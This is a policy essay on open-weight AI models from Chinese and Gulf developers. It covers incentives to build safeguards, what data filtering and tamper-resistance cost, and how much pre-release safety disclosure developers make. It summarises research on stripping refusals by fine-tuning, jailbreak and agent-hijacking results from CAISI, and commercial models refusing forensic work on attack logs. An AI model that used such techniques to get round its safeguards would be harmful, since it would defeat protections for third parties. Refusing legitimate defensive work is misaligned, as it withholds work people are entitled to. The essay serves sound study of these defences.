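Those who see a risk of dependence reply that a model goes out of date. A ministry can keep its copy of Qwen indefinitely, but within a year it will probably want a better one, and it will need someone to fix bugs and maintain the surrounding software. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* describes how Alibaba and Z.AI went beyond publishing weights in 2025 and began building engineering tools and interfaces around their models. According to 李 and 唐, some people in South Korea's industry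 worry about developers that supply both the model and the cloud it runs on. A customer that has adopted both would find it harder to switch suppliers.

Developers can quickly change the licence terms for a new version. On 5 November 2026 Baidu released its model Ernie 5.5 Flash Base under a licence that excludes South Korea, the European Union and Britain. 김 reports that the exclusion also covers derivatives and text the model generates. That month MiniMax excluded the same places and the United States from the licence for an image model. It cited local AI regulation, copyright and content safety, since it can't ensure that outsiders who modify the model follow the rules.

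Other changes have loosened restrictions. Tencent excluded South Korea from the preview of its Hy3 model in April 2026, then released the full version in July under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no regional limits. Baidu used the same licence for an Ernie 5.5 model only weeks after releasing another that excluded South Korea. Kim Hyun-ju of South Korea's AI and software industry association said the unpredictability is a bigger problem than any general tightening. She was reluctant to guess at Baidu's intentions because the company never explained the exclusion.

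These cases show that developers have some power over users who want the next version, but not that the Chinese state is using that power. The frequent reversals look more like companies working out their legal risks than a coordinated policy. A new licence also doesn't change the terms of models already released, so a company that built its product on a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 can keep using it under those terms.

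How much this dependence matters will vary with the alternatives. South Korea's programme aims to match the performance of Chinese open models and is due to publish its next results in February 2027. But its previous round produced models with 250 billion to 750 billion weights, models that Kim Hyun-ju says are too large for many small companies to run on their own servers. Those companies need models closer in size to the small Qwen models they can already download, and she wants the programme to produce smaller Korean models as well.

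## Three views on whether seeking influence weakens the incentive to build safeguards

A developer that wants everyone to build on its model has to decide how much to spend on safeguards before release. Seeking influence might lead it to spend less, because nobody is paying for safety. It might instead spend more, because a disaster would spoil the goodwill it hoped to earn. Or the motive might matter little, because most of the harm from misuse falls on strangers regardless of who released the model. Several writers support parts of these arguments, usually while discussing something else, and they don't always accept the conclusions.

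### No paying customers, remote liability and a race to launch

The argument that seeking influence weakens safeguards starts with the loss of paying customers, who can push a developer to make its model safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows mathematically how this pressure could arise. One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. A safer model saves the agency money, so the supplier can charge more for access and has a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for the mistake. It may still invest too little, because it must bargain over the fee and receives only part of what the investment is worth to the agencies.

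Tsoy leaves open-weight models to future work, but a developer that publishes its weights and charges nobody has no fee to raise. Moonshot keeps some of the incentive to build safeguards because it sells hosted access and wants a share of what other hosts earn, while a publicly funded institute does not.

The best reply is that wanting adoption can create the same incentive as charging a fee. A travel agency won't build on an unreliable model just because it is free, particularly when it can choose between several free ones, so a government that wants its model used has to make it reliable. But this only helps with faults that adopters notice and care about, and those don't appear to include the risk that a stranger could use the same model to plan an attack. Stanford HAI finds that cost, ease of deployment and performance on specific tasks appear to drive adopters' choices. In Axios' *AI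 race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer similarly says that cheaper models are fast and capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

The law can also treat a free model more leniently. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product, and can require a manufacturer to pay compensation for a defect even if it wasn't negligent. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the latest date for enforcement. But the Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and its recitals (its explanatory introduction) generally treat supply by non-profits as non-commercial. If a company built a medical chatbot on an exempt model and the chatbot's advice injured a patient,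 the patient could seek compensation from that company but not from the model's developer. According to the European Commission, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, likewise applies to open-source software only when it is supplied commercially.

A non-commercial motive can therefore directly reduce a developer's legal exposure, but by less than it first appears. A free product can still count as commercial, and the recitals give the examples of products given away in sponsoring campaigns and products made for publicly funded services. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract cloud customers, so it would probably struggle to claim the exemption, but MBZUAI has a better case. The Directive also excludes purely financial losses, so someone who lost their savings to an AI-written scam would generally have no claim under it against either developer.

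The last part of the argument is that releasing a model quickly brings prestige. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day of its release, a first for a Chinese model. With two more months of safety testing, Moonshot might have missed the top place and would certainly have missed the Shanghai conference.

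But commercial rivalry creates the same pressure. Kotasthane and colleagues quote Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, as saying that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, the company's AI team cancelled their holiday travel and slept on the office floor until they had shipped a competitive model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies that delay releases for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that governments may face a similar trade-off. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that can give defenders access to a model before its wider release. Because the laboratory also considers what it would lose by delaying that release, it may give defenders less time than would be best for society. The result is the same whether the laboratory would lose money or prestige.

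Developers can resist the pressure. In August 2026 Z.AI said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. But Z.AI is a listed company with paying customers, so its decision is weak evidence about developers that mainly seek influence. The delay was also a small sacrifice by the industry's standards, since Moonshot had held back K3's weights for almost as long in July, when it had an obvious commercial reason to do so.

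*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) comes close to arguing that seeking influence weakens the incentive to build safeguards. It says open release can be "privately excessive" when it wins adoption or establishes a technical standard while third parties bear the harm from misuse. This description fits a state seeking influence well. But the paper also lists undercutting a competitor's product among the possible gains, so the problem it describes applies to commercial developers too.

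### Reputation, fear of misuse at home and patient money

The opposite argument is that a government seeking admiration has more to lose from a disaster than a company seeking sales. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says a cyber catastrophe blamed on a Chinese model could damage China's international reputation, and compares the possible recriminations to those over the Covid pandemic. A company could withdraw the product and rebrand, which is not an option for a country.

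Companies worry about their reputations too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the survey, says that the long-term damage from releasing risky models could give companies stronger reasons to invest in safety than short-term competition would suggest. So the argument works only if the state has more at stake than a company or is better at looking ahead.

Its main weakness is that reputation only motivates developers if they get blamed for the harm. A developer has no record of what people do with a downloaded model they run privately, and a victim of fraud will rarely know which model wrote the email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. China might lose almost no goodwill over thousands of small scams written with a retrained Qwen model, even if together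 they did more damage than one famous attack. If an attacker had removed the safeguards first, the developer could also point out that it had included them. A sponsor that mainly feared bad headlines would have good reason to add refusals that a journalist could quickly test, but much less reason to pay for robust safeguards.

A government might also want safeguards because it fears misuse at home. Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests, or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen, could lead Beijing to reconsider open releases. But he also gives reasons to doubt that this fear has had much effect so far. Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but didn't, so he infers that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable. They are probably confident that identity checks and surveillance would stop dissidents from using an open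 model to organise. The political restrictions that developers train into the weights protect the Party but don't protect a foreign hospital from ransomware.

Officials may also expect some warning of danger. Chinese models have tended to trail American ones by about six months, and several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. Beijing could then block its own companies' next releases. This would give officials a reason to delay building safeguards, but waiting is becoming riskier as models such as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro narrow the gap.

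Finally, a government can pay an institute to spend another six months on safety, whereas a company that is running out of cash may have to launch before it has finished testing. But the funding gives the institute no particular reason to spend the extra time on safety, and governments also have dates they want to meet. Abu Dhabi timed its announcement of K2 Think for a late president's birthday, and MBZUAI launched K2 Horizon before the training data it had advertised was publicly available. Neither was a safety failure, but government funding evidently doesn't remove the pressure to launch.

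### Harm that falls on strangers

One can accept parts of both arguments and still think that motive matters little. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares many potential harms from AI to pollution and tobacco in this respect. A hospital that loses its patient records to an attacker using an open model is probably neither the developer's customer nor the audience a government hoped to impress, so with either motive, the developer has little reason to consider the hospital's losses.

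*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports the premise but uses it to make a different point. It calls managing misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest because the risks of a release spread across borders. However, when the interest is shared, each country can also leave the work to others.

The best reply is that motive helps determine whether the weights become public. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed when it apparently expected to earn more that way. A government that wanted the model to spread would have had a reason to publish it. Two developers with public weights might have equally weak incentives to build safeguards, but the one seeking influence is more likely to keep its weights public after closing them becomes profitable. Its motive would then greatly affect safety through the decision to keep the weights public, even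 if it did not affect the safeguards inside the model.

### A simple model of the developer's choice

A little arithmetic helps to separate these effects. Commey describes a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus the share of the resulting harm that it bears itself. He uses this to compare ways of releasing a model, but the same trade-off applies to a single safeguard. A developer adds the safeguard if:

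share of harm it bears × harm avoided > direct cost + value of adoption lost

The share of harm includes anything that makes the developer suffer when others do, such as lawsuits, lost customers or embarrassment. The direct cost covers staff, computing power and delay. Adoption lost is what the developer gives up when users choose a different model because of the safeguard. A developer can value that loss in money or influence.

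Suppose a safeguard would prevent harm worth 50, cost 2 to build, and reduce adoption by an amount worth 1 to the developer. These figures and the shares of harm in this table are invented for illustration.

| Who decides | Share of harm borne | Benefit to the decider | Cost plus adoption lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial provider of a hosted model | 20% | 10 | 3 | Gains 7 |
| Open-weight developer, seeking money or influence | 2% | 1 | 3 | Loses 2 |
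| State sponsor of an open-weight model | 10% | 5 | 3 | Gains 2 |

The safeguard is worth having for society, since it avoids harm of 50 at a total cost of 3. The open-weight developer would still leave it out, because adding it would make sense only if the developer bore more than 6% of the harm. The developer's motive matters only if it changes one of the numbers.

A sponsor's motive could change how much it values adoption. Suppose the state sponsor wants users so much that it values the lost adoption at 4 instead of 1. Its total loss from adding the safeguard is then 6 and its benefit is 5, so it leaves the safeguard out, even though it bears five times as large a share of the harm as the open-weight developer. A hosted provider that valued adoption just as highly would still gain a net 4 from adding the safeguard.

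Motive could also change the share of harm that a model's sponsor bears. A government that wants admiration may bear more than a company would because harm damages its reputation, while a non-profit may bear less if the law exempts it from liability. Nobody has measured these shares, so the 10% for a state sponsor is a guess.

The incentive would also vary a great deal between states. If harm from misuse fell evenly on the world's population, about 17% of it would fall on people in China and little more than 0.1% on people in the UAE. If governments cared only about harm to their own residents, Beijing would therefore have far more reason than Abu Dhabi to want safeguards. But in China, companies such as Moonshot usually make the decision, and harm to the country's residents affects their choice only if officials find a way to pass the incentive on. Abu Dhabi pays for its models directly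 and could tell its institutes to add a safeguard, but it would have to be motivated mostly by reputation or concern for foreigners.

A hosted provider probably bears a larger share of the harm than an open-weight developer, because it keeps records that can connect it to misuse and a court or regulator can order it to change its service. Its safeguards are also likely to avoid more harm, since users can't retrain a model they can't download. The table uses the same figure for harm avoided, 50, for every developer, which overstates the effect of safeguards on open-weight models. If users removed the safeguard from enough downloaded copies to cut the harm avoided to 20, the state sponsor's benefit would fall from 5 to 2, and it would no longer add the safeguard. The hosted provider's result would stay the same.

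The harm avoided could be smaller still if dangerous users have other options. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that determined adversaries already reach frontier capabilities by tricking hosted models or by training their own models on those models' answers. Commey distinguishes these sophisticated attackers from opportunistic ones, who have few alternatives and so gain nearly the full benefit of a public release. Even a removable safeguard may deter some opportunistic attackers. Its value depends on how many of them would otherwise have attempted an attack, a number that Commey says nobody has measured.

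These calculations leave out people's convictions. Engineers may refuse to release something they think is dangerous, and a founder such as Liang Wenfeng, who wants other engineers' respect, may care what they think of his company's safety work. The calculations are still useful for checking claims about motive, because anyone who says that seeking influence makes developers careless should be able to say which number it changes.

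### Safeguards that adopters want and safeguards that protect others

Some safeguards attract users, though the example has so far treated every safeguard as driving them away. The travel agency in Tsoy's example wants a chatbot that doesn't invent legal advice, and a bank wants a model that an attacker can't trick into revealing customers' data. *Beyond the Binary* describes rising demand for security tools for open-weight models. One such tool, Protect AI's Guardian, has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of open-source models through its integration with Hugging Face.

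For reliability and security, then, adoption lost can be negative, meaning that the improvement gains adoption. If a reliability improvement costs 2 and wins adoption worth 3, a developer will make it even if the developer bears none of the harm. A developer that values adoption more highly will have a stronger incentive to make it. Seeking influence could therefore lead a state to invest more in the protections that adopters want and less in any that put users off. Judging the developer's attitude to safety by how well the model works for a bank could give much too favourable an impression.

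Limits on dangerous knowledge mainly protect third parties, and some adopters actively dislike safeguards. Models without them are plentiful. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with removing safeguards, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found that uncensored models on the site averaged 15,461 downloads each. Many of the people who download them may just be annoyed by needless refusals, but a developer that wants their goodwill still has a reason to make its models refuse less.

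Refusals can also hinder people who are trying to prevent harm. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, the commercial hosted models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. The incident was good publicity for a Chinese model, partly because it did work that others had refused. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted systems and having a vetted model of one's own in reserve.

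Cybersecurity is an unusually hard case because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. By contrast, a bank that uses a model to summarise contracts would never notice if the model contained less information about making pathogens. The bank wouldn't pay for that safeguard or switch models because of it, so the developer could lose almost no adoption. With the other figures unchanged, an open-weight developer that bears 2% of the harm would still gain only 1 from a safeguard that costs 2. It would add the safeguard only if the cost fell below 1 or if somebody else paid.

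## What robust safeguards for downloadable models require and cost

Whether a safeguard is worth adding depends on how much it costs and how much harm it still prevents once anyone can retrain the model. Casper and colleagues say that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the retraining burdensome. Spending on safeguards before release therefore limits potential misuse to people with the skill, data and computing power to restore what the developer removed.

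### Why safeguards added late are weak

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Refusal training comes later and changes how the model responds, but it leaves most of its knowledge in place, so further training can make that knowledge usable again. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) applied such training to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, but it still did well on ordinary tests.

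Researchers have tried to make safeguards added late in training harder to remove. "Unlearning" methods train a model to perform badly on a dangerous subject, and one of them, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. Other methods simulate an attacker during training and teach the model to withstand the attack. Inventors of such defences often report that the defences survive hostile retraining on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack them, even the best defences last only several hundred steps, where each step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. According to Tse and colleagues, the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls this work promising but so far hard to make robust.

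### Deep Ignorance

A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The filtering was meant to leave the models knowing little about biological weapons. As a fairly harmless substitute for testing that knowledge directly, the paper used expert-written questions on related biology.

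They used a language model to list revealing terms from 24,453 biology documents. Their strict filter discarded any training document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final training stage. A less strict filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier (a model that sorts text) and kept those it classified as harmless.

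On the harder version of the biology test, the strictly filtered model scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing, compared with 36.3% for an unfiltered model. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 44.9% to 43.2%. When O'Brien and colleagues used the gentler filter for the final stage, the general knowledge score was almost the same as the unfiltered model's.

They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were all added late. Retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

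The barrier to an attack is low in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost little more than $100 at $3 to $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, because the benchmark they used and its data sets cost over $200,000 to make. They leave open how much data of that quality an attacker would need.

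Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on questions they otherwise couldn't answer when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no model withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. An attacker who can find the right paper may not need much help from a model. But a model that can search the web might find the paper for the attacker, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how much filtering would limit such a model.

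Filtering works better for precise scientific knowledge than for general behaviour. Writing a fraudulent email doesn't require rare facts, so a filter could hardly remove that ability without ruining the model. Filtering out hacking knowledge would also make the model less useful to defenders.

### Later results for and against filtering

OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering may achieve little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology-related data sets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology.

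Removing individual tokens from training data looks more effective than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested both methods, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model also got slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

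The effect grew with model size, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in protein-sequence models with up to 3 billion weights. This trend is encouraging for frontier developers, but Kimi K3 is about 1,500 times larger than Rathi and Radford's largest model.

A model that lacks some knowledge at first may still learn it quickly. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that a filtered model with a billion weights needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one book, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This is much less than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because predicting the text of a paper is easier to relearn than answering expert questions.

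By adding active suppression to filtering, Glarou and Jaggi raised the number of tokens an attacker would have needed twentyfold, to 2.09 million, which is still only about 20 books. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The model lost slightly more ability in biology than it did with filtering alone.

The most serious challenge to *Deep Ignorance* comes from a test of its own models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers changed the weights, using little compute, in a way that left the models' answers the same but altered how quickly they learned. They then retrained the models on questions from the biology benchmark and measured their accuracy on those questions and on new ones.

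| Model after retraining | Practised questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with the cheap change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. The filtered model caught up completely on practised questions, which supports this, but it closed only about 60% of the gap on new ones. With only three runs per model and scores that varied by several points, the remaining gap could be real or due to chance. The test also ran for only 293 steps, far fewer than the original.

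The paper's theoretical point is harder to rebut. It proves that a lack of information in the weights does not alone guarantee slow relearning, because the speed also depends on how the weights are arranged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published two months earlier, cited filtering's tenfold advantage. That figure now needs retesting against attackers who know about this kind of change.

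### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Developers can learn from such a test what they would be giving away, but it adds no protection. Tse and colleagues consider such testing necessary for open-weight releases.

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which is too little to build an equivalent model from scratch. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They taught the biology copy to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, and they trained the cybersecurity copy on 264 hacking puzzles.

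The biology copy improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused requests. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On outside tests, it averaged about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. The cybersecurity copy barely improved, and without hints it solved none of the exercises that simulated an attack on a whole network. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither copy reached OpenAI's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

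OpenAI also justified releasing gpt-oss on the grounds that it added little danger beyond that of existing open models. The comparison somewhat overstated the danger gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not also retrain the rival models to be dangerous. But they warn that a series of releases could each add only a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. A developer that always compares its model with the latest open one would miss this cumulative increase.

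### Staged release and withholding

A developer can also delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. It might first let vetted experts test the model, then sell hosted access, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Z.AI followed this order with GLM-5.3, starting with security partners in controlled settings. During the hosted stage, the developer can watch how people use the model and improve its safeguards. However, would-be attackers may wait for the weights, so a few weeks without signs of misuse are weak evidence of what they will do after release.

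The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if its risk would be acceptable even with its safeguards removed, and its developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or restricts access, for example to approved researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

Casper and colleagues discuss a compromise in which users download most of a model and the developer keeps the rest on its own servers. The developer keeps some control, but constant communication between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

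Withholding a model is the most reliable protection, though not a complete one. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Open models are also less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so withholding a dangerous model may only delay the danger until a competitor publishes something similar. The delay can still be useful if defenders use it to fix the software flaws the model can find.

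### What this would cost

None of these studies prices a full set of safeguards for a frontier model, but they allow a rough estimate. The table uses a budget of $200 million, the figure Kotasthane and colleagues give for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026.

| Item | Rough cost | Share of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for filtering | $0.3–1.7 million | 0.2–0.8% |
| Computing for worst-case tests | $1–10 million | 0.5–5% |
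| Staff and expert data | $6 million | 3% |
| Delaying the whole launch by a month | $25 million | 12.5% |
| Lost ability | Unknown | Unknown |

Applying the gentler filter in *Deep Ignorance* throughout training added 0.83% to the computing needed. The same share of a $200 million training budget would be about $1.7 million. But filtering work grows with the amount of text, not the size of the model, so the share should be smaller for a frontier model. The paper's filtering run took 1.5 days on 80 chips. Scaled up to 20 trillion tokens at $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $300,000. Separate filters for several subjects and languages would add to this.

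The range for worst-case tests is the attacker budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed, and OpenAI may have spent more or less. The staff figure is a guess that assumes 20 specialists at $500,000 a year for six months, plus $1 million for expert data in five subjects. Without any delay, the total is $7 million to $18 million, or roughly 4–9% of the training budget.

Delaying a release could cost more than everything else combined. If a new model doubled Moonshot's mid-June 2026 revenue rate of $300 million a year, each month of delay would cost the company $25 million in revenue. Holding back only the weights would cost much less, since the company could sell hosted access in the meantime. A laboratory that earns nothing from its models would risk only the prestige of being first.

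The worst financial risk is having to retrain a model from scratch. Casper and colleagues point out that this may be necessary if a developer doesn't learn that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run. Retraining could cost another $200 million, although trying the filter on small models first should reduce this risk.

Lost ability is the hardest drawback to estimate. *Deep Ignorance* reports small losses, but it tested models far weaker than commercial ones, and standard tests might miss damage to specialist work. A gap in virology, for example, could matter to a government that wanted its model to impress medical researchers.

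### Who could pay, and who could copy the results

A well-funded state laboratory could afford all this, since the upper estimate of $18 million is 6% of what Abu Dhabi's TII pledged to the Falcon Foundation. Expertise may be scarcer than money. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by attacking it with some of the best training methods in the industry. A laboratory with weaker methods could run the same test and badly underestimate what a skilled attacker could do.

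Filtering is also available only to developers that pretrain their own models. A lab that builds on Alibaba's Qwen, as MBZUAI did with the first K2 Think, inherits whatever that model has already learned.

Much of the research is a public good, meaning that one developer's use of it leaves no less for others. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code, and Glarou and Jaggi published their code. A government could pay once for good classifiers and tests in many languages and let every developer use them, which would reduce everyone's staff and data costs. Some material is too risky to share freely. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out, and OpenAI did not release its worsened copies.

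Each developer would still have to pay for its own computing, accept delays and lose some of its model's ability. If Alibaba removed dangerous biology knowledge from Qwen while a competitor released an equally capable model that still had it, Alibaba would take on these burdens and the public would gain very little.

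## What safety work state-backed developers have done before release

Developers differ greatly in how much safety work they have done before a release. OpenAI and Meta tested whether their open-weight models could help with serious attacks, while most Chinese companies and Gulf institutes published much less. This difference does not establish that seeking influence makes developers careless, because most of the Chinese companies have commercial motives too, and the developers also differ in how capable their models are, how much they can spend and what their governments require.

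### Promises and disclosure in China

Chinese companies rarely publish safety results when they launch a model. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and for nine of those, or 1.1% of the total, the results were available by launch. The 857 probably include many minor versions that few developers anywhere would test separately, and the companies may have run tests they never published.

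DeepSeek apparently did some safety work before release. DIGITIMES cites a South China Morning Post report that the company quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks, meaning severe dangers from the most capable models. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singaporean non-profit, says that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, regularly publish risk reports, partly to support fundraising. If she is right, investors reward American companies for disclosure, while Chinese companies worry that disclosure would unsettle the market. American companies would then look more careful even if both groups ran the same tests.

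At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.AI and Abu Dhabi's TII and G42 joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in promising to define intolerable levels of risk and publish a plan for staying below them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect data and be more transparent.

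DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its first detailed safety report, which covered that model, in September, in the supplementary material of a *Nature* paper. The tests compared R1 with models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched in February, so at least some of the testing took place after R1's release. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and said its filters made the hosted service considerably safer. It also acknowledged that further training could compromise the protections in a public model.

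On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a more systematic policy. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones:

- If the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard assessment.
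- If it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but trails the closed ones, DeepSeek must also analyse the risks further, reduce them and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
- If it matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also document that the remaining risk is well below its "red lines".

Before opening a model, DeepSeek will also test it without the filters that protect its hosted service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The assessment covers what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough, according to 赵's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026).

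This policy improves on publishing a safety report months after release, but it has gaps. Comparing each model with the strongest open one allows the gradual increase in danger that Wallace and colleagues warned about, since every release raises the baseline for the next. Switching off the filters is also a much weaker test than OpenAI's method of retraining the model to be dangerous. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the most capable models. It does promise to keep its safety testers independent of the teams that manage releases, and to state in each future model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it published the model.

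刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests. The usual worry about free models is nearly the opposite, that too little money is at stake.

Other Chinese companies have also begun to do more safety work before release. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before releasing it. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), MiniMax found that its new M4 model could break some modern encryption schemes and attack the company's own infrastructure. It restricted some capabilities in the public version and planned to offer them only to selected research institutions in China. Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's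 weights in August for safety reasons. Tencent, MiniMax and Z.AI are all listed companies with paying customers. Their precautions fit the idea that revenue encourages safety, although their models are also more dangerous than those of most state institutes.

### American government tests

The best-known outside tests of Chinese models come from a rival government's agency, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

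DeepSeek did badly in CAISI's security tests. One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent is working on, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents running on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures don't give a separate result for gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the evaluation.

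The government used the results to promote American products. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His comment gives readers a reason to check what CAISI chose to compare, though it doesn't invalidate the measurements.

CAISI's next two evaluations of Chinese models didn't measure how well the models refused dangerous requests. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, mainly for ability. The model scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, compared with 49.5% for gpt-oss and 73.5% for GPT-5. On CVE-Bench, another set of hacking tasks, it scored 50.5%, compared with 42.2% for gpt-oss. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for ability and cost, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

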